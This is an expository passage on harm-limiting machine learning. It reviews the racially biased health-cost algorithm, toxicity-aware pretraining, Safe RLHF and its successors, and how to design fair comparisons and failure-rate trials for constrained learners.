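The best-documented case from a system in use is an American health algorithm that used the cost of care to measure illness. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

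The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

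To show how the disparity affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the White and Black patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm nevertheless predicted cost accurately. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues trace this to unequal access to care and to differences in how patients and doctors interact. Any accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

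The failure came from choosing cost as the target, rather than from dilution. If dilution were the cause, the model would make large errors in predicting costs for Black patients, who account for 12% of the records, and giving those errors more weight would reduce them. The model had no such large errors to reduce. Counting each Black patient's error seven times would give the groups roughly equal influence, but the model would still predict cost.

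A constrained learner would have done no better if its limit had been defined on the same label. Suppose the hospital had required that Black and White patients with the same score differ in cost by no more than 5%. The actual difference was about 3% at the median and 4% in the top group, so the algorithm would have met the limit at both points and passed a safety test. A larger data set would only have increased the statistical confidence in that result. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly says that conventional validity checks would have cleared the model.

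Requiring equal selection rates for Black and White patients doesn't depend on the cost label, but it would have made the problem worse. Black patients were 12% of the sample and already 17.7% of those above the threshold, so equal rates would have reduced their share. A useful constraint would have limited the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, which requires a measure of illness.

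Obermeyer and colleagues tested the remedy by training three new models that differed only in their label, using two thirds of the data for training and the rest for evaluation. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. When the label was avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays, their share was between those two figures. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

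The 26.7% is a better estimate of what a new label can achieve than the 46.5%, which the researchers got by rearranging patients whose actual health they already knew. The new label is still imperfect because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* examines the same choice of labels and reports that a measure called AEquity can identify the less biased one from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 records.

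### Separating the objective from other causes

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the mechanism because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. Most large commercial systems are proprietary, so an outsider who finds a disparity has to guess where it came from. Even their experiment isolates only the effect of the label. All three new models were standard learners, so the results don't show what a limit on harm would have added.

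People's decisions also affect what follows from a score. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on the patient's medical practice and insurance history. Someone who knew only who had enrolled could not have isolated the algorithm's effect.

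Medical images present a similar difficulty because the properties of patients and their scans overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks used to identify abnormalities in mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, made a missed abnormality more likely even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities. Researchers who simply compared patients by race could therefore have identified the wrong cause or found nothing.

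In the chest X-ray study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a single network trained in the standard way. Their results show that its average performance hid a dangerous weakness, but not how much of that weakness a different objective would have removed. To measure that, someone would have to label the drains in the training images, train the same network once on the average objective and once with group DRO, and compare the two versions on patients without a drain.

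## Language models: predictive training and limits on harmful output

A language model learns to continue text. Its developers split a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. This stage is called pretraining. The average loss over N tokens is

−(1/N) Σ log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Pretraining has no separate limit on harm, so it is a standard learner.

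### Why good prediction reproduces harmful text

Suppose that 2% of forum posts with a certain opening go on to insult someone. The loss is lowest when the model gives an insult a probability of 2%. Lowering that probability to 0.1% would raise the average loss at this point in the text by about 0.04. When the model writes continuations by sampling from these probabilities, about one in 50 will contain an insult, and more training data will only bring that rate closer to 2%.

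The harm arises because the training target is wrong, as it was for the health algorithm that predicted cost. People want helpful and harmless text, but training favors typical text. Dilution is not the cause, because the model has learned the rare cases well.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the kind of experiment that is missing for chest X-rays. They trained the same small network, with 124 million parameters, under different objectives and with the same budget of 3.32 billion tokens. In their main task, an existing classifier estimated how likely each sentence in the training text was to be toxic. They compared ordinary training with five ways of using these scores:

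- Filtering discards the documents with the worst average scores.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence, then asks the finished model to continue from the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.
- Two weighted methods, borrowed from reinforcement learning, give better sentences more influence on the loss.

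The researchers then drew 4,096 samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction, and the toxicity of the worst samples fell by a similar factor. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on tests of language understanding, but not on writing working code. Filtering also greatly reduced toxicity. In the other two tasks, which concerned personal information and code style, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method did.

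The same classifier scored the training text and the samples, so some of the improvement may reflect the classifier's systematic errors. The models also remained open to attack when Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. After ten rounds, conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary training, but all the models' toxicity scores were still rising.

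Conditional training minimises the same average predictive loss as standard training, but on text that includes markers. The model still learns to write toxic sentences, and would presumably produce them after a "bad" marker. The extra information changed the result, as it did with the job applicants. None of the five methods sets a limit on harm, so the experiment compares objectives and doesn't test constrained learning.

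Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary pretraining followed by conditional training on the second half of the data. This scored 0.0018 for personal information, compared with 0.0013 when they used the markers throughout. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that restates these findings, cites one follow-up, the 2023 technical report on Google's PaLM 2. That project got good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining text.

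### One reward for two aims

The more common approach is to correct the model after pretraining, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is

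1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

Often a single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who must choose between them has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different annotators will weigh them differently. RLHF with a single reward is a standard learner, in which enough helpfulness can outweigh some harm.

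### Separating cost from reward

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model was meant to give unsafe answers a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero.

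They wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the *mean* cost instead.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they collected new prompts by trying to provoke harmful answers from the model. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. The test prompts were chosen largely to provoke harmful answers, so neither figure shows how often the models give such answers in ordinary use. The reduction reflects both the limit on harmful output and the three rounds of new data.

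Two smaller comparisons come closer to isolating the limit's effect. In one, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall preference on the first-round answers, then ran conventional RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. This compares Safe RLHF directly with a standard learner, but the labels changed along with the algorithm. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65% of overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, so Safe RLHF's more consistent labels may account for part of the difference.

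The other comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too heavily, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too heavily. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value gives the same objective at the end of training. So Safe RLHF's advantage must come either from the multiplier changing during training or from its reaching a good weight between those tested. The question isn't settled, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

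### Adding a held-out test

Safe RLHF applies its constraint to the sample. In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues added a safety test to make High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). Its harm function is the model's mean cost minus a tolerance τ that is zero or negative.

During training, HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic limit:

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

The finished model then faces the usual safety test, a t-test on prompts held back from training, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) if the model does not pass. (The printed algorithm compares the t-test's upper bound with 0 even when τ is lower. This must be a slip, because a model could then pass with a mean cost above τ.)

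The pessimistic margin in HC-RLHF is large. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test adds a margin of about 0.02 standard deviations, whereas the published settings imply a K between 0.5 and 1, depending on whether the batch size counts one processor or all four. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and τ is 0, Safe RLHF can stop at a mean cost of 0, while HC-RLHF has to reach a mean cost between −5 and −10.

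The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba, and Llama 3.2-3B from Meta. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers trained one version of each model with HC-RLHF and another with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. Among prompts that both versions answered safely according to the cost model, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF answer higher 70.21% of the time for Llama and 92.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

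A separate language model also judged answers to 100 unseen prompts. The article calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies it as the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

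The lead is clearer for helpfulness than for harmlessness. If the two versions were equally harmless, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Llama's about 6% of the time and one as large as Qwen's about 10% of the time.

The safety test only accepts or rejects a finished model, so any improvement in the answers has to come from training, where HC-RLHF had the stricter limit. These results therefore don't measure the value of the test. Safe RLHF might have done as well on harmlessness with a lower τ. The optimiser may have differed too, since Chittepu and colleagues describe a simpler training method for HC-RLHF than the one Dai and colleagues used. The results also don't show what either method gains over conventional RLHF, because the baselines were Safe RLHF, which is already constrained, and the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning.

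### Thirty trials and five thresholds

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 prompts resampled from the same collection. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none had a mean cost above zero on a large held-out set.

An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, so the result supports the guarantee for this task. But the task was easy. The pessimistic limit had already pushed the candidates well below zero, and the safety test never rejected one. The trials did not include Safe RLHF, so nobody knows whether it would have failed.

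Safe RLHF does appear in a second experiment, on Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts and one trial at each of five tolerances.

| Tolerance τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | within limit | within limit | within limit | over limit | over limit |
| HC-RLHF | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit |

How to interpret the two failures depends on whether the researchers retrained Safe RLHF for each tolerance, which is unclear from the article and its appendices. They describe Safe RLHF elsewhere as having a tolerance of zero, and a single model trained at zero, with a mean cost of about −8, would produce exactly this row of results. In that case, Safe RLHF missed two limits it was not trained to meet. If they did retrain it, the failures are better evidence that a model can meet a limit on the sample and still exceed it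 on new prompts. Even then, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, one trial per tolerance provides little evidence about the failure rate.

The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the data. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and they leave this to future work. NSF is less reassuring here than in the diabetes example. The researchers suggest that a developer who gets NSF could go back to the base model, but in their comparison GPT-4o-mini rated the HC-RLHF version more harmless than the fine-tuned Llama model on 85% of prompts.

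### What the cost model measures

HC-RLHF limits the average output of a cost model, so a harmful answer that the model scores as harmless doesn't count against the limit. Dai and colleagues found that their cost models agreed with human safety labels 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two, when the data included answers to deliberate attacks. Training makes such errors matter more because it favors answers with high reward and low cost, and a harmful answer wrongly scored as harmless can have both. A held-out test that uses the same cost model cannot detect these errors, however many prompts it includes.

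Another difficulty is that a cost of zero has no fixed meaning when the cost model is trained only on comparisons. Such a model learns differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave its predictions unchanged. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu and colleagues omitted this step. Their limit of τ = 0, and their finding that 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF answers were safe, therefore depend on where the cost model's zero happened to fall. A developer could correct this by checking the cost model against labelled answers before choosing τ.

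### How mild answers offset severe ones

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on the mean cost can allow serious harm. Suppose 90% of answers have a cost of −10 and the other 10% have a cost of 50. The mean is −4, which satisfies a limit of zero, although one answer in ten is seriously harmful. In the robot tasks, a limit on expected cost also limited how often disasters could happen, because costs could not be negative. Here costs can be negative, so very mild answers can offset any number of severe ones.

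Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation" and demonstrate it. They began with a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the mean limit therefore did not make it safer.

The RePO method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A safe answer then counts as zero cost, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. Training optimizes only for helpfulness when an answer is safe, and also for lower cost when it is unsafe.

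| Model | Share safe, by cost model | Share safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untreated | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned only | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, the mean costs of Safe RLHF and RePO were close, at −12.50 and −13.85, but Safe RLHF gave more than twice as many unsafe answers. RePO's average reward, which measures helpfulness, rose slightly on both models, while Safe RLHF's fell. For Alpaca-7B, however, Peng and colleagues compared their model with one that Dai's group had already released, so the two may differ in more than the cost rule. The Llama comparison is better controlled because they trained both versions themselves.

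The two columns come from different sets of prompts, so the gap between them does not directly measure the cost model's errors. Still, the GPT-4 figures are a reason not to rely on the cost model alone. RePO is meant to produce a safe answer to every prompt, but in practice it penalises the average excess cost with a capped multiplier, and GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

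### Limiting the tail

A developer may care more about how bad the worst answers are than about how many exceed a set limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the new model's costs with that of a reference model, here the fine-tuned one. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost.

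That is hard to impose exactly, so the RAD method sorts each model's costs and compares them rank by rank. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments. The developer can weight the ranks. If only the worst ranks count, the method targets conditional value at risk (CVaR).

With equal weights, the requirement is weaker than dominance because it ignores ranks that get worse. Suppose the mildest 90% of answers improve by 12 points and the worst 10% worsen by 200. The improvements average 10.8 points over all answers, which meets the requirement, but the mean cost rises by 9.2. The article's theorem therefore guarantees a reduction in risk only if no rank gets worse. The researchers report that such deteriorations typically shrink toward zero during training.

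They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and gave Safe RLHF a mean-cost limit of −10, to match the required improvement. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Share of answers safe, by cost model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, all ranks weighted equally | 92% |
| RAD, one chosen rank | 88% |
| RAD, worst ranks only (CVaR) | 97% |

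The version that targeted a single rank was also the least stable, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. The CVaR version cut the proportion of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. It reduced average cost by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did, so Safe RLHF would have ranked higher in a comparison of means. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. Some intermediate weightings reached 96% with about the same helpfulness.

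The result was closer on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9%, and tied on the rest. Those figures varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. A version whose weighting rises steeply towards the worst ranks had a clearer lead, 28.0% to 19.9%.

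RAD has no held-out test, so it does not bound the probability of returning a model that breaks its limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses held-out data and defines harm by human ratings. The method calibrates a machine's ratings against people's, then controls the mean human-rated harm over the worst half, quarter or tenth of answers. In its experiments, the realised risk stayed at or below the target. The method requires extra sampling to produce each acceptable answer, but the amount fell as the machine's ratings agreed better with people's.

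Other methods do not change the trained model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer, so a developer could change the trade-off without retraining the model.

The models in the Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, RePO and RAD experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Testing these methods on larger models is difficult because measuring a failure rate requires training the same model many times. Chittepu and colleagues chose the smallest of their three models for the 30 trials to make the repeated training feasible.

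## What a fair comparison requires

Suppose one lab trains a constrained learner, another trains a standard one, and the constrained model does less harm. The limit on harm may be the reason, but the first lab may also have used more data or a larger network, or tried more settings, and any of these can reduce harm without a limit.

### Equal information and equal tuning

Image classifiers trained on photographs and cartoons often do badly on sketches. Researchers have published many specialised methods for handling such changes of source, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether those methods were the reason accuracy had risen. The researchers compared eight of them, including group DRO, with ordinary training on seven image collections. They gave every algorithm a random search over 20 settings for each source held back for testing. They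 repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that a lucky search would show up as variation between repeats. After 45,900 training runs, they concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training was as good as the best methods available.

Their ordinary networks also beat the best published results, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on a dataset called PACS. That comparison is less fair than the one within their own study, because they used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS. It does show how easily a method can get credit for gains that come from a better network. The same doubt applies to *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), which reports a 10.1% improvement over group DRO on one dataset but takes its competitors' figures from earlier papers.

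Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If researchers use the test source to choose settings, they should say so, and should not compare the result with a baseline whose settings were chosen without it. In the image experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered accuracy on the worst group by about 15 points for both standard training and group DRO.

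Giving every method the same settings is not fair either. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a benchmark of seven fairness methods that had used the same settings throughout, and in which one method, HSIC, ranked best. HSIC compares pairs of people within each batch of training data, so it works better with large batches, and most of the benchmark's data sets were large. On two small data sets, it was not clearly the best. When the researchers varied batch size, learning rate and network design, several methods did about equally well on almost every data set.

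Tuning doesn't always change the ranking. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, first ran its fairness methods with default settings and then searched for better settings. The trends stayed largely the same, though the search was needed to establish that.

Methods given the same number of tuning runs can still use unequal amounts of computing time. On one census data set in the study by Ganesh and colleagues, ordinary training took 6 minutes 45 seconds and the slowest fairness methods took 10 minutes 40 seconds. In the time that 20 runs of a slow method take, a user could try 31 settings of ordinary training. Researchers should report both the number of runs and the total training time.

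Data used for tuning are also part of the information a learner receives. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* describes tuning on additional data sets, because repeatedly checking unfairness on the same records would bring back the problem of multiple comparisons. Using additional data protects the guarantee, but a standard learner in the same comparison should get that data as well.

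Shared software helps reduce the less visible differences. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) uses one common interface to run four methods that alter the training data, so all four start from the same five data sets and their output is used to train the same kinds of classifier.

A fair comparison gives every learner the same access to group labels. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair* that some fairness methods need to know a person's group for every prediction, which is often infeasible. For the invented job applicants, a separate line for each group had a mean squared error of 0.50, while the best single line within the limit had 0.91. If only one learner could see the new applicants' groups, the comparison would mostly measure the value of that information.

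### Comparing models at the same limit

Comparing the accuracy of two models is fair only when both must satisfy the same limit, because a stricter limit usually lowers accuracy. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found unfair comparisons with a simple method called postprocessing, which takes an ordinary model's scores and picks a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups' error rates match. Earlier studies usually required postprocessing to match the rates exactly but allowed its competitors a small gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of postprocessing that allows any chosen gap.

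Cruz and Hardt also found that competing methods often started from different underlying models. Suppose an ordinary model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points between groups, and a constrained model B is 79% accurate with a gap of 5, so neither is better on both counts. Their remedy, "unprocessing", removes the limit on the gap and chooses the cut-offs that make B most accurate. If B then reaches only 81%, A probably has the better scores, and adjusting A's cut-offs until its gap is 5 points should match or beat B.

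In each of 11 scenarios, Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method, training 11,000 models in total. Adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every size of gap between groups. Some constrained models were more accurate on test data than ordinary models of the same type. Cruz and Hardt suggest this may be due to extra computation, and one of the constrained methods took about ten times as long to train.

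This is a demanding baseline for new fairness methods, but postprocessing needs each person's group at the time of the decision, so it would not suit an employer whose résumés omit that information. Cruz and Hardt studied only tables of data with at least 49,000 rows, and only gaps in error rates. Sampling error is small with that many rows, so their results don't show how postprocessing compares with a Seldonian algorithm on a few hundred records.

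### Separating the search from the safety test

A Seldonian algorithm differs from a standard learner in how it searches and in whether it tests the result. If researchers compare only the two complete algorithms, they can't tell which difference prevented the harm. They need four learners, one for each search method with and without the test.

The table gives approximate results for 10,000 of the invented job applicants, with a tolerance of 0.1. Each search uses 2,000 applicants, and the safety test, if there is one, uses the other 8,000. The results in the table are calculated from the stated distributions, not taken from published work.

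| Search | No safety test | With safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (least squares) | always returns a line, which always breaks the limit | almost always returns No Solution Found (NSF) |
| Constrained, with the doubled margin | always returns a line, which breaks the limit in about 3% of runs | returns a line in about 72% of runs and breaks the limit in fewer than 0.1% |

The "no safety test" column shows the effect of the constrained search, which cuts the failure rate from 100% to 3%, already below the permitted 5%. The bottom row shows the effect of adding the test, which removes nearly all the remaining failures, but 28% of runs now end in NSF. The test on its own, in the top right cell, prevents harm but produces nothing useful.

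The balance was different for insulin dosing, where the safety test alone was enough to prevent the failures.

Both constrained learners in the table leave the same margin for sampling error. Without a margin, about half of the runs would break the limit. If one learner had both a margin and a test and the other had neither, the comparison would attribute the margin's effect to the test. Chittepu and colleagues' comparison of HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF has this weakness.

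An employer who does not plan a safety test has no reason to set 8,000 applicants aside. A constrained search on all 10,000 could aim for a measured gap of 0.067 and break the limit in about 5% of runs. Its mean squared error would be about 0.94, compared with about 0.99 for the Seldonian lines, and it would never return NSF. Researchers should therefore run the untested learner twice, once on the search data alone to isolate the test's effect and once on all the data to measure how much performance is lost by adding the test. That loss looks large here partly because the search chooses only one slope. With thousands of weights, selection error would make the gap measured on the training records much less reliable.

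The comparison should also include a tuned penalty, since an experienced user of ordinary software would probably try one. Thomas and colleagues ran penalties with fixed values of λ. It would be fairer to try perhaps 20 values, measure the gap for each on held-out records, and keep the smallest λ whose gap is within the limit by the same margin. If the constrained search does no better than this, its advantage is convenience.

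For reinforcement learning, one more baseline would show whether a result comes from caution or from measuring harm separately. This baseline applies the safety test to the ordinary objective, so it returns a new policy only when the evidence shows that the expected return will not fall. Thomas and colleagues included it in their additional insulin experiments. Because the return covers both high and low blood sugar, the baseline can return a policy that increases one if it reduces the other enough. If it prevented low blood sugar as reliably as a learner with a separate limit on it, caution alone would explain the result.

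Thomas and colleagues also suggest that Fairlearn could become part of a Seldonian algorithm that tests candidate solutions and rejects unfair ones. Running Fairlearn on the student records with and without that test would isolate the test's effect better than comparing Fairlearn with a different classifier.

### Scoring No Solution Found

Suppose a learner finds a dosing policy that improves on the old one by 10 units, but in only 20% of runs. In the other 80% it returns NSF and the patient keeps the old policy, for a gain of zero. The average gain over all runs is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Averaging only the runs that return a new policy would give 10.

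Now suppose a standard learner gains 6 units in 80% of runs and loses 10 in the rest. Its average gain is 2.8, which is higher than 2, but it makes the patient worse off in one run out of five. A doctor choosing between the two learners needs to know both the average and the failure rate.

Averaging only the successful runs is also misleading because a learner tends to return NSF when the data are unfavourable, so its successful runs come from the easier data sets. Its competitor has to return a model for the hard ones too. Researchers should run both learners on the same data sets and include every run in the average.

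In the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues plotted the average return twice, once counting NSF as the doctor's original policy and once using only the runs that changed it. They could count NSF this way because the patient already had a policy. The student classification experiment had no existing classifier to fall back on, so its accuracy curves need to be read alongside the solution rates.

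Whether learning is worthwhile can depend on the fallback. An employer could use the résumé score as the prediction, which is the line with a slope of 1 and has no gap and a mean squared error of 1.00. With 10,000 applicants, the Seldonian algorithm's lines have an error of about 0.99, so it gains almost nothing over this fallback. If the employer's present procedure instead had an error of 1.5, returning a line in 72% of runs would reduce the average error by about 0.37. An employer who gives every applicant the same prediction would have a gap of 2 points, three times that of least squares, so whenever the algorithm returned NSF, the employer would continue to cause more harm than the standard learner does.

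A fair comparison also needs to measure how severe failures are, as well as how often they occur. With 10,000 applicants, a learner that allows a measured gap of up to 0.1 fails about half the time, but its failures exceed the limit by about 0.016 on average. Least squares exceeds it by 0.57. Judged by failure rate alone, the first learner looks half as bad as least squares, although its average excess is about 35 times smaller. Researchers can report both the average and the largest excess among failed runs.

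### How many trials are enough

If a learner's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

The 30 trials of HC-RLHF were just enough to test its permitted failure probability of 10%. Testing a limit of 5% would have taken 59. Three repeats, as in the study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, are useful for comparing average accuracy but give almost no information about rare failures.

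Even a few failures greatly increase the number of trials needed to show that a learner's failure rate is below a given limit. With 200 trials, four failures are the most a learner can have if the results are to show, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 5%. Five failures are too many, even though they are only 2.5% of the trials.

Trials that end in NSF count as successes under the Seldonian definition. If a learner returns 20 models in 200 trials and none is harmful, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5%. But someone who has just received a model may want to know how often *returned* models are harmful. Only 20 cases are available for that estimate, so the upper limit is 14%.

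The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials that reuse the same records are not. Thomas and colleagues drew the training sets for their 250 classification trials from one pool of 43,303 students. On average, two sets of 1,000 students would share about 23, while two sets of 20,000 would share nearly half their students. Every trial also measured harm on students from the same pool, so if the pool was unusual, all 250 trials were unusual in the same way. The HC-RLHF trials have the same weakness because they resampled prompts from one collection.

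Even a weak correlation between trials can raise the upper limit substantially. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of trials and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two trials. With 250 trials and a correlation of only 0.02, the equivalent number is about 42, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to about 7%.

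Researchers can avoid shared training records by dividing the pool into separate blocks. The student data would provide 30 separate training sets of 1,000 and leave 13,303 students for measuring harm. Thirty trials give an upper limit of 9.5% at best, and larger training sets would allow fewer trials. Simulators and invented populations don't have this problem, so they are worth using alongside real records.

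### Measuring harm independently

A learner that minimises a flawed measure of harm will look good on that measure. To avoid this, researchers can train on one source of labels and evaluate on a better one. Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on people's guesses about how 856 school students would do, then measured accuracy and fairness against the students' actual results, which they assumed to be much less biased. Such data sets are rare and usually small, so their benchmark also includes census data with only one set of labels.

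Researchers should choose the measure before they see any results. The same benchmark covers seven definitions of fairness, three ways of forming groups, and two kinds of output (scores and yes-or-no decisions), which makes 42 combinations. A researcher who chose among them afterwards would have a good chance of finding one that favours a preferred method. The choice of groups alone can hide harm, since a model may treat women as a whole and Black people as a whole acceptably while harming Black women. Using smaller groups helps researchers locate such harms but makes it harder to measure them accurately.

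A second measure may reverse the ranking. In the applicant task, suppose the harm that matters is underrating someone by more than 2 points. Least squares underrates 1.3% of group A and 0.1% of group B by that much. The line with a slope of 0.95, which satisfies the limit on mean errors, does so for 2.0% of A and 1.6% of B. Its errors are more evenly balanced between the groups but also more spread out, so large errors are more common in both.

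Rare harms need a separate test with enough cases to observe them. Researchers should also change the population and measure again. If members of group B began describing themselves slightly more favourably and their résumé scores rose by 0.1, the gap for the same line would grow from 0.10 to 0.195. An employer would want to know how quickly each learner gets worse as the population changes.

### Limits the standard learner never received

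Many published comparisons count how often a standard learner breaks a limit it was not designed to meet. One can object that this is unfair, because least squares minimises squared error, as its user intended, while the constrained learner wins only because it also takes the gap into account. The researcher's choice of tolerance can also decide the result. Least squares fails on every large set of applicants at a tolerance of 0.1, but with 10,000 applicants it would almost never fail at 0.7, even though its predictions would be the same.

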